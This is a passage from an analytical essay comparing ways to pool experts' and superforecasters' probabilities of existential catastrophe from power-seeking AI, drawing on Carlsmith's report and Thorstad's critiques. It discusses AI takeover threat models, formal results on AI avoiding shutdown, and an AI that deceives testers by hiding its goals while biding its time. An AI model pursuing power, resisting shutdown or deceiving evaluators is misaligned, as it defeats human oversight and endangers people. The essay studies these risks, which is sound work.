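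A limit of 8.3 points is also not very reassuring when the true risk may be small. If eleven reviewers had said 0.1% and Soares had still said 77%, the average would be 6.5%, or 65 times the other reviewers' estimate.

Mennen argued that a very low probability need not rest on very strong evidence. If it had to, averaging's insensitivity to Thorstad's exact answer would look like a fault. In Mennen's example of 20 coin flips, one expert gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while a second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's number is more extreme, but the second is the one claiming to know something remarkable about the coin.

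Thorstad's reasoning has something in common with the first expert's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), written after his review, examines the leading defences of the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad argues that none establishes the claim in a form strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. Refuting a case for danger is different from finding evidence of safety, so how low the probability should go depends on how likely power-seeking seemed before anyone made the case.

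Readers of the reviews disagreed about his number. One, commenting under Carlsmith's post, "guffawed" at it and linked to a training exercise in setting probabilities. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are fine in principle, because someone who considers millions of distinct possibilities must judge most of them very unlikely. But this reader agreed that some of the reviewers' numbers were "pretty ridiculous".

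On the rival-models view, the exact value of Thorstad's estimate hardly matters. If he is right, catastrophe is very unlikely whether the probability is 0.00002% or 0.1%, and nearly all the expected loss comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

The same reasoning can give very wrong answers. A commenter under Mennen's post gave the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 10%. The average is about 1%, so a ticket for a $1 million prize would seem to be worth $10,000, though the nine informed people would value it at one cent. Averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth.

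A reply in the same discussion accepted the example and recommended something like a trimmed median for such cases, but added a second example with almost the same numbers and the opposite lesson. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and answer about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 10%. The one high answer is now the informed one, and nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the numbers.

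Anyone can check the lottery answer by counting the possible tickets. No such calculation exists for power-seeking AI, so there is no comparable reason to dismiss Soares and Kokotajlo as the foolish tenth person. But they haven't looked up the answer in a database either. In both the lottery and database examples, the average should depend on a judgement about who knows more, which equal weights leave out.

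### Rival models or partial evidence

The argument for averaging fails when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. Ord illustrated this with three playing cards, a jack, a queen and a king, dealt to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B each see only their own card, and both say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so C must have it and is certain to win, even though every kind of average of their answers is 50%.

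Mennen accepted that such cases exist and gave one of his own. Two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Each expert's evidence is three to one against the claim, which combines to nine to one, so the right pooled answer is 10%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right pooled answer would be 50%. The experts end up at 25% in both cases, so no rule that uses only their final estimates can be right both times.

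Carlsmith's reviewers all answered the same questions about the same report, so they are not much like the card players. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but its 5% estimate "much too low". He and Carlsmith drew different conclusions from much of the same material, which is closer to having rival models than to holding different cards.

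Still, it seems unlikely that exactly one reviewer is right and the rest have nothing to add. Nanda's 9% and Levinstein's 12% are too close to treat as competing theories. A reviewer can also be right about timelines and wrong about alignment, which Bates allowed for by mixing different people's answers to the premises. And some reviewers had probably already taken other people's views into account. For instance, Carlsmith's summary of Kokotajlo's objections includes an argument based on giving pessimists at least minimal deference.

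Sevilla, replying to Ord, agreed that averaging probabilities is right for experts who reason from incompatible assumptions. For people who have already weighed up everything they know, he preferred averaging the log odds, though with low confidence.

The panel may contain both sorts of disagreement. To allow for that, the reviewers can be sorted into a high group (Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland), a low group (Thorstad and Anonymous 2) and a middle group of the other seven. Averaging log odds within each group and then averaging the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size, gives 15.9%. Moving Lifland to the middle group gives 14.1%. The arithmetic pool is therefore high mostly because it treats the high group as holding a separate theory with a 2 in 12 or 3 in 12 chance of being right. That chance is just the group's share of the reviewers, which partly reflects whom Open Philanthropy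 chose to invite.

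## The case for averaging the log odds

Sevilla makes averaging log odds his default, partly because the method has done well on questions with known outcomes. He also thinks plain averaging discards information from extreme answers. In his example, an outsider who is fairly unsure about an event gives it a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance. The plain average is about 5% either way, even though the lower answer reflects much stronger evidence. Averaging the log odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

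The choice matters little when the answers are close together. Sevilla took four published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, between 0.39% and 2.21%, and the two methods gave about 0.8% and 1.1%. For Carlsmith's reviewers, the two results differ by a factor of 13. Sevilla acknowledged that sensitivity to extreme answers would be unwelcome if the answers were noisy. He thought such cases were uncommon and "somewhat contrived", but Carlsmith's panel may be one of them.

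### When extreme answers come from better information

A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a situation in which extreme answers deserve extra weight. The chance of an event starts at 50% and moves up or down as news arrives. Each expert follows the news until some random moment and then reports the current chance, but nobody knows when each expert stopped. As news accumulates, the chance tends to move towards 0% or 100%, so the experts with the most extreme answers have usually seen the most news. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, with a larger advantage when the news was more volatile. Mennen at first thought the simulated experts were overconfident, then realised he had misread the model and called it "far more sensible" than he had thought.

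In the simulation, distance from 50% is a good sign of knowledge because everyone starts at 50%. Carlsmith's reviewers had no common starting point. One could have started at 0.001% and stayed there, while another could have started there and moved a long way to reach 2%. The commenter who wrote the simulation also considered such models "at best weakly informative" about which method to use in practice.

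### Updating before or after pooling

Sevilla's main theoretical argument is that averaging the log odds is externally Bayesian. When the experts agree on how strong the new evidence is, updating each estimate and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose two experts put the probability of an event at 10% and 50%. They then see evidence that both consider three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three, which moves them to 25% and 75%.

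| | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the evidence | 30% | 25% |
| Pool first, then update | 56% | 50% |
| Update first, then pool | 50% | 50% |

If new evidence triples every expert's odds, it adds ln 3 to each expert's log odds, so the average also rises by ln 3. The pooled estimate therefore changes as it would if the group were a single person updating on that evidence. Averaging probabilities doesn't generally have this property.

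Albert Madansky introduced this property in 1964. Twenty years later, the statistician Christian Genest proved that, under some technical conditions, only weighted geometric averages have it. If every expert is to count equally, the weights must be equal, which gives the geometric-odds pool.

The order of pooling and updating can matter a great deal for Carlsmith's reviewers. Suppose all twelve consider some new evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their probabilities and then updating gives 67%, but updating each probability and then averaging gives 37%. The geometric mean of their odds rises to the equivalent of about 11% in either order.

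By Mennen's reasoning, updating the experts' estimates and then averaging them equally leaves out part of the update, because the experts' weights should change too. In the example with two experts, suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The first expert would have given the evidence a 24% chance of appearing, and the second 40%. The second expert predicted it better, so their weight should rise from 50% to 62.5%. The weighted average of the two updated estimates, 25% and 75%, is then 56%, the same as pooling first. If the weights change in this way, plain averaging also gives the same answer in both orders.

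This seems to answer the objection that plain averaging is inconsistent. The remaining disagreement is about whether the weights represent chances of being right, which should change with evidence, or a fixed commitment to treat everyone equally.

The reviewers also disagree about how strong much of the future evidence would be. For instance, news that APS systems had become feasible would raise Wallace's answer about tenfold but hardly change Anonymous 1's. External Bayesianity gives no guidance on how to pool their answers in that case.

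### Matching the pool to a score

The computer scientist Eric Neyman motivated the two averages differently, by linking each to a method of scoring forecasts. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

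For the earlier experts who say 10% and 50%, the plain average is 30%, and averaging the log odds gives 25%. The table shows how much better each pooled forecast would do than the two experts do on average.

| Pooled forecast | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.040 better | 0.040 better | 0.294 better | 0.043 better |
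| 25% | 0.033 worse | 0.068 better | 0.112 better | 0.112 better |

Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 30% guarantees an improvement of 0.040 whatever happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 25% gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Someone who has already chosen a scoring rule therefore has a reason to prefer one pool to the other.

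The geometric-odds pool of the twelve reviewers' estimates would score 0.25 higher than their average logarithmic score, whether or not catastrophe happens. The arithmetic pool would score 2.8 higher than that average if catastrophe happens, but only 0.08 higher if it doesn't. The geometric-odds pool therefore has the larger guaranteed gain, but judging pools by their guaranteed gain gives no extra weight to being right about a catastrophe.

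The two scores also treat near-zero answers very differently. If catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had said 0.00002% would score 10.8 points worse than one who had said 1% on the logarithmic score, but only 0.02 points worse on the quadratic score. A person who thinks the first forecaster would have made a far worse mistake should find the logarithmic score, and so the geometric-odds pool, more natural, though this isn't evidence about whether 0.00002% is a mistake.

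### Experts who have seen different things

External Bayesianity is about evidence that everyone sees, but people often consult several experts because each has seen different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg ask how much of this private evidence a geometric pool can recover.

In one of the paper's examples, geometric pooling recovers everything that two people know between them. They start with the same beliefs about two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails, so together they know the result was heads, then tails. Averaging their probabilities gives a one-third chance to each of three results, including two that one person or the other knows to be false. A geometric pool multiplies their probabilities for each result, takes the square root, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Any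 result that either person has ruled out gets zero, which leaves only the true one.

An answer of exactly zero should therefore sometimes override the other person's answer, because the person who gave it has looked at the coin. However, the method requires both people to report a probability for every possible result, and Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that asking them what they saw would be easier. Some other pooling rules also get this example right.

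Geometric pools do less well when people report their beliefs about how biased the coin is. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100, the pool gives the beliefs of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses, when it should give those of someone who saw 100 in 200. The pool is centred on the right value but is less confident than it should be, because it uses only half the evidence. With 50 such people, it would use only a fiftieth.

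Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove a result that favours plain averaging for questions like Carlsmith's. Suppose two people start by thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it 198 times. One sees a single head and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 1%. The other sees 19 heads and puts it at 10%. Mennen's first example uses the same two probabilities.

| Method | Chance of heads on the next toss |
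| --- | --- |
| Average the two predictions | 5.5% |
| Average the log odds of the two predictions | 3.2% |
| Geometric pool of beliefs about the bias, then predict | 5.5% |
| Update on all 396 tosses | 5.3% |

Pooling two people's beliefs about a coin's bias geometrically has the same effect as averaging their predictions arithmetically, though the match is exact only when both have seen equally many tosses and their starting beliefs have a suitable form. A good argument for pooling the beliefs geometrically can therefore be an argument for plain averaging of the predictions. Carlsmith's reviewers predicted a single event, and there is no record of the fuller beliefs behind their predictions. Pettigrew and Weisberg call their overall findings "a mixed bag".

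### How far the near-zero answers move the pool

With twelve respondents, dividing one person's odds by ten divides the pooled odds by the twelfth root of ten, about 1.21. Each further zero after the decimal point in Thorstad's answer would therefore lower the pooled odds by about a sixth. The effect of one zero is small, but enough zeros would bring the pooled odds arbitrarily close to zero.

| Change to the panel | Geometric-odds pool |
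| --- | --- |
| None | 1.3% |
| Leave out Soares | 0.8% |
| Leave out Anonymous 2 | 2.4% |
| Leave out Thorstad | 3.4% |
| Leave out Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 7.4% |
| Raise Thorstad's answer to 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Read Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" as 0.0001% | 1.1% |
| Lower Thorstad's answer to exactly zero | 0% |

The other ten reviewers' estimates pool to 7.4%, higher than Carlsmith's 5%. Anyone who uses the 1.3% therefore needs to think that Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's answers contain a lot of information about the risk.

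### Thorstad's reasons

In his review, Thorstad wanted more clarity about what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness the argument requires. He asked for a more positive case that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that they would disempower humanity permanently. The last two points match his very low estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

In 2023 he explained the first of them at length, separating the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will try to get it. He considered the first claim nearly trivial for sophisticated agents, since even toddlers and toads would be better able to get what they want if they controlled more resources. That doesn't mean they are disposed to disempower humanity.

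Thorstad's 2026 paper adds a third, stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power *to a catastrophic degree*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system would have to care so little about such things that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

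Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some extent. Even a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he thinks the known examples are far too mild to support the argument. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects systems trained on a very broad range of material to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It declined to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why that would be wrong.

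Thorstad also examines mathematical attempts to show that power-seeking is the normal case. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other choices let it reach several states. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, most favour keeping more options open, and so avoiding shutdown.

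He replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can't leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either people could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same. In the second case, we can learn little from counting states about what real agents will do.

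### Carlsmith's side of the argument

The questionnaire given to reviewers summarises Carlsmith's main reason for the premise that Thorstad put at 0.1%. The first step is that it may be hard to give an APS system roughly the right objectives. The second is that wrong objectives will probably favour seizing power, because the vast majority of possible objectives do. The Dreamland example is a good objection to the second step if "the vast majority" refers to a count of possible reward functions. It is a weaker objection to the first step, which is about how well training works.

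Carlsmith's reply to Garfinkel also applies to the GPT-4o test, since a system that was biding its time would give the same reassuring answer about tumours. Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned systems may have reasons to deceive people, but he thinks more argument is needed to show that this would lead to catastrophe.

Even if all of Thorstad's criticisms are right, they don't obviously justify an estimate of 0.1%. Moving from Carlsmith's 40% to 0.1% would require evidence that is over 600 times more likely if alignment is not especially difficult than if it is. Thorstad has published criticisms of the case for danger, but little independent reason for a figure that low. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that it is hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses no existential risk.

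The structure of the survey may have made very low answers too easy to give. A commenter under Carlsmith's post suggested that people should be more hesitant to give a step in a chain a very low probability than a very high one. Giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody would find outrageous, but giving it 0.1% cuts the final answer by a factor of a thousand, and later steps can't raise it again.

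Thorstad's doubts are still some evidence that the central premise is weaker than Carlsmith believed, because he had thought about it and has continued to defend those doubts in detail. But the geometric-odds pool depends on exactly how small his number is, and his arguments support a low number better than they support that particular one. If his answer were 5,000 times higher, he would still be strongly sceptical, but the pool would double.

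### A possible misreading

Anonymous 2's review gives less information. The reviewer's main objection, about links with human misuse of AI, could be a good criticism, but it is not a reason to think the risk is below 1 in 100,000. If anything, it suggests that Carlsmith left out ways for things to go wrong. The reviewer was also hesitant about the definition of APS systems and thought that human misuse might provide early warnings.

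The possible misreading of the catastrophe premise therefore matters a lot. Replacing 0.001% with 0.5%, the upper limit that the reviewer's other answers imply, would raise the pool from 1.3% to 2.1%. Even then, the reviewer's "far below 1%" for disempowerment would keep their answer among the most optimistic, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.

### Sevilla's exceptions

Besides his exception for incompatible models, Sevilla makes one for outliers. If some outliers are poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen, he would remove them and average the remaining log odds. If that isn't possible, he would use a method that resists outliers, such as the median. He also warns against applying these exceptions blindly and choosing whichever outcome one likes best.

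Showing that Thorstad is poorly calibrated would be difficult. His answer is 1 in 5 million, so checking a record of similar judgements would take many millions of questions. Removing him just because his answer is so far from the others would be circular, and the same reasoning might remove Soares. The reason for removing Anonymous 2 is the possible misreading, which doesn't depend on the size of the answer. Leaving out only Anonymous 2 gives 2.4%, which looks more defensible for this method than either 1.3% or 7.4%.

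The exception for incompatible models may apply as well. Sevilla said that whether to use it probably depends mainly on how much people's information differs. Averaging log odds should work better for forecasts that combine information from independent sources, and averaging probabilities should work better for models that divide the possibilities between them without overlap. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Soares and Thorstad in particular have views of how AI systems will behave that can't both be right, so the case for averaging the log odds is weakest for their answers, which are the ones it affects most.

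Another commenter asked Sevilla about estimates of extinction risk that spanned many orders of magnitude because they came from fitting different distributions to the same data. The commenter had used the median. Sevilla saw its intuitive appeal but thought the mean was more appropriate, because most of the uncertainty came from the possibility that extreme outcomes were much more likely than they seemed. He would still have reported both, to show how easily the estimate could change.

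## The case for the median, and the superforecaster panel

The median of the reviewers' final answers is 2.75%. It would be the same if Thorstad had meant one in ten thousand instead of one in five million, if Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" had meant 0.5%, or if Soares's "more than 77%" had meant 99%. For these three reviewers, the median depends only on Thorstad and Anonymous 2 being below the middle and Soares being above it. This is an advantage on a panel with several bounds and a possible misreading, because nobody has to decide how to code the difficult answers.

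In a letter to *Nature*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) defended the median by comparing pooling to a vote, arguing that a majority would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. He wanted juries to use the median to set damages and councils to use it to set grants. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, he objected that the average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". By Galton's argument, Carlsmith's panel would reject both of the other pools, because nine of the twelve reviewers gave answers below the arithmetic pool of 16.8% and eight gave answers above the geometric-odds pool of 1.3%. The reviewers divide six against six at the median of 2.75%.

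A fair vote isn't necessarily accurate. Galton's letter was part of a discussion about a competition in which some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, the mean was 1,197, and the ox weighed 1,198. One competition is very little evidence, and Galton said he was not trying to settle whether medians are better than means in general.

A better argument from accuracy applies when the answers contain random error. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) points out that the probability scale is compressed near 0% and 100%, so errors there tend to push the average towards 50%. Suppose three people would all say 1% on careful reflection, but one overstates the odds tenfold and another understates them tenfold. They report 9.2%, 1% and 0.1%. The average is 3.4%, while the median is 1%. Averaging the log odds also gives 1% here,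 but only because the two errors are the same size. If the low answer understated the odds a thousandfold instead, the median would still be 1%.

With the median, it also makes little difference whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. If all twelve reviewers multiply their odds by ten, as in the earlier example, updating the median gives 22.0%, and taking the median of the updated estimates gives 21.8%. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same amount leaves the reviewers in the same order, so the same people stay in the middle. With an odd number of reviewers, the two results would match exactly.

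### What the median leaves out

The median is insensitive to the extreme answers but quite sensitive to the ones in the middle.

| Change to the panel | Median pool |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.75% |
| Leave out Soares | 2% |
| Leave out Soares and Kokotajlo | 2% |
| Leave out Thorstad | 3.5% |
| Leave out Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 6.25% |
| Lower Tarsney's answer to 2% | 2% |
| Raise Tarsney's answer to 9% | 5.5% |
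| Raise Wallace's answer to 9% | 6.25% |

Galton noted that removing one value moves the median by only half a place. That makes little difference with 800 guesses packed closely together in the middle, but it can change the median a lot with only twelve answers. The answers just above the middle are 3.5%, 9% and 12%, so dropping the two lowest answers more than doubles the median. Dropping the two highest has a smaller effect, because the answers just below the middle, from Wallace and Anonymous 1, are both 2%.

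The median in effect depends on two answers, Tarsney's 3.5% and one of the two answers of 2%. If Tarsney had used Carlsmith's 65% for the probability of high-impact failures instead of 40%, his final answer would have been 5.7% and the panel's median 3.9%. A modest change in Tarsney's estimate for one premise would therefore move the median more than a thousandfold change in Thorstad's answer. That seems hard to justify unless the extreme answers are mostly noise.

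The median can also be the same for panels that should worry a decision-maker to very different degrees. Suppose the three middle reviewers kept their estimates, but the five above them all said 99% and the four below them all said 1.9%. The median would be 2.75% and the average 42.5%. If the five had instead said 4% and the four had said zero, the median would still be 2.75%, but the average would be 2.3%. Anyone who thinks each reviewer has some chance of holding the correct model should prepare much more seriously for the first case than for the second.

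A separate problem arises when people have different evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) distinguishes finding a typical prediction from finding the one that somebody with all of the group's information would make. The two can differ widely. When Mennen's two experts both fell from 50% to 25%, the right pooled answer was 10%, but the median can't be lower than the lowest estimate. The paper's argument is about means, but the median has the same limitation. The paper concludes that means suit disagreements caused by error, that other methods suit disagreements caused by different information, and that real forecasts usually contain both.

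On Carlsmith's panel, error probably explains much of the difference between 0.1% and 0.00002%, since few people can reliably judge probabilities that small, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between 2% and 77%, where reviewers gave detailed and incompatible accounts of how AI will develop. The median ignores how extreme an estimate is in either direction, which is easier to defend for Thorstad's very low estimate than for Soares's and Kokotajlo's high ones.

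### The superforecasters' three rounds

The best-known figure from the separate panel of superforecasters is also a median. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The panel had 21 superforecasters from Good Judgment, 10 of them with expertise in AI. They worked alone on their reviews and the survey between August and October 2022. The survey included an extra question about whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly.

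Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Others joined at this stage. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for final updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. The median probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
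| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Multiplying the first four medians gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Nearly all the difference in the overall estimates comes from the last two premises. The superforecasters' figure for disempowerment is an eighth of Carlsmith's, and their figure for catastrophe is less than half of his. They seem to have expected dangerous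 systems and serious accidents, followed by recovery.

### Why the medians don't multiply

The six medians from May 2023 multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the panel's overall answer. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, and three people and two premises are enough to produce it. The person with the median estimate on one premise often doesn't have the median estimate on another, so the six medians may form a set of estimates that nobody on the panel holds.

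| | Premise A | Premise B | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Second person | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third person | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The median estimate for the whole chain is 8%, but the medians for the two premises multiply to only 4%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median estimate for the chain. If the third person gave both premises 50%, the medians would multiply to 25%, and the median estimate for the chain would still be 8%.

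When the superforecasters worked alone, the product of their median estimates for the premises was three times their overall median. By May 2023, the product was only a fifth of the new overall median. Over that period, the medians for the last two premises fell by more than half and nearly half respectively, yet the overall median tripled.

The arrival of new forecasters could explain some of that. Another likely reason is that some superforecasters didn't get their overall answer by multiplying the other six. One with AI expertise gave six answers that multiply to 0.007% and an overall answer of 5%. Another's six multiply to 0.4%, with an overall answer of 15%. They may have distrusted the chain of premises or misunderstood how the questions fitted together. In either case, the panel's 1% and its premise medians are better read as answers to separate questions than as a single argument.

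### Three pools for the superforecasters

Carlsmith's public spreadsheet lists the superforecasters' individual answers only for the round they worked alone, so readers can't pool the final-round answers in other ways. Carlsmith made two adjustments to the data he received. One superforecaster had given separate forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and he averaged them because they were distorting the median. The original data also listed 0.01% as another superforecaster's answer to several questions. After reading the review, Carlsmith replaced these entries with "No answer" or loose bounds, such as "Well below .5%" for the overall question.

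Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters have a numerical final answer. The other three gave "Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%".

| Answers used | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 18 numerical answers | 2.6% | 0.25% | 0% |
| The same, without the answer of 0% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| All 21, with the three unclear answers as high as possible | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
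| All 21, with the three unclear answers near zero | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0% |

The spreadsheet rounds the median of 0.25% to 0.3%. The median would have been 0.2% if Carlsmith had kept the 0.01% he removed, so his adjustments barely change it.

One superforecaster's recorded answer of 0.0% makes the geometric-odds pool exactly zero, though the spreadsheet may have rounded down a tiny positive number. The same person's entry for disempowerment is also 0.0%. If that meant anything below 0.05%, the six premises would multiply to at most 0.0000015%. Using that figure gives a pool of about 0.09%, roughly half the pool with this person left out. The median barely changes whether the answer is kept at zero, replaced or dropped, which is the best practical argument for using the median on a panel like this.

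The arithmetic pool has the opposite weakness, because five people who answered between 5% and 15% supply 94% of the total. Two of them are the superforecasters whose overall answers were far higher than the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Using those products instead would lower the pool from 2.6% to 1.5%.

The superforecasters working alone gave lower estimates than Carlsmith's twelve reviewers under every pooling rule, by factors of roughly 6 to 11. But the comparison has to use the same rule for both panels. The superforecasters' average of 2.6% is almost the same as the reviewers' median of 2.75%, so comparing those two figures could suggest that the panels agreed. Similarly, the published 1% should be compared with 2.75%, not 16.8%.

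Expertise in AI made little difference to the typical final answer. The median was 0.15% for the ten superforecasters with AI expertise and 0.35% for the eight others who gave numerical answers. However, on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the experts' median was 20% and the others' was about 95%. Some of the experts may have had unusual views about what makes a future valuable. Other experts may have misread the premise, as Anonymous 2 possibly did.

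### The forecasts for AGI

Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2023 the superforecasters' medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would drive humanity extinct, or drastically curtail its potential, by 2200.

The panel's 40% on the AGI question looks odd beside its 80% for the timelines premise in Carlsmith's chain. Carlsmith noted that the two are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. APS systems need not match people at every task, and the timelines premise requires only that they be feasible to build, while the AGI question requires that AGI exist. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI that is superhuman at hacking or persuasion decades before AI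 that can match people at every task.

Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the definition. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting project held in 2022, superforecasters put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" by 2060. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports a follow-up survey in which they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree.

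The 6% is easier to reconcile with the panel's 1%. Multiplying it by the 40% for AGI gives about 2.4%, though this is only a rough guide because these are medians too. That figure covers 130 more years than the 1% and includes any loss of control over AGI, whether or not the system was seeking power. Someone who thought that more than half of the danger lay after 2070 could give both estimates. Quoting only the 1% would then understate how much long-term risk the panel saw.

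### How far to defer

Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also saw the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. But that premise can't account for most of the gap, because replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% would only raise the product of the panel's premise medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

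Carlsmith accepted that consistency required him to lower his estimate somewhat. Someone who would become more worried if the superforecasters gave higher numbers must become less worried if they give lower ones. How much less depends on what the person expected. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel's estimate will be lower, and would move to 14% if it were higher. To be consistent, they should move to 9% if it is lower. Carlsmith had thought the lower result more likely, so a small change was reasonable for him. It is less clear that a reader with no prior expectation should move so little.

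He also gave what may be the best reason for deferring more. He thought that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. Such skill wouldn't necessarily show up in their written arguments. If he is right, finding the reviews unpersuasive is weak evidence that their numbers are wrong.

The superforecasters' record on AI is mixed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, but that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more, and that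 language models did much better than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Correcting that mistake would not obviously bring Good Judgment's panel up to Carlsmith's figure. Its members already gave the timelines premise 80%, more than he did, and raising this to 100% would lift their total only from 1% to 1.25% if their other estimates stayed the same. Their low total depends on their estimates of what happens after dangerous systems are in use, which benchmark scores don't measure. Still, forecasters who underrate what AI will be able to do may also underrate its chance of overpowering the people who try to stop it.

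More discussion might not remove the disagreement. Carlsmith compared his position to that of the tournament's subject experts, who still disagreed with its superforecasters after debating them. One participant replied under his post that barely any arguing had happened, at least in their group. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people together specifically to explore such disagreements. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

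Giving Carlsmith and the superforecasters equal weight still requires choosing a pooling rule. Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. If we treat that as 10%, his estimate and the superforecasters' 1% are the two numbers in Mennen's first example. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The median of two numbers is their average, so it is also 5.5%.

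The superforecasters' 1% also dates from May 2023 and shouldn't be treated as their current view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. That question is much broader than Carlsmith's fourth premise, so it can't be used to update the panel's 25%.

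## Pooling the premises before multiplying

The pools so far have combined the reviewers' final answers. Most reviewers also gave a probability for each premise, so we could instead pool their answers to each one, such as timelines or incentives, and multiply the six pooled figures.

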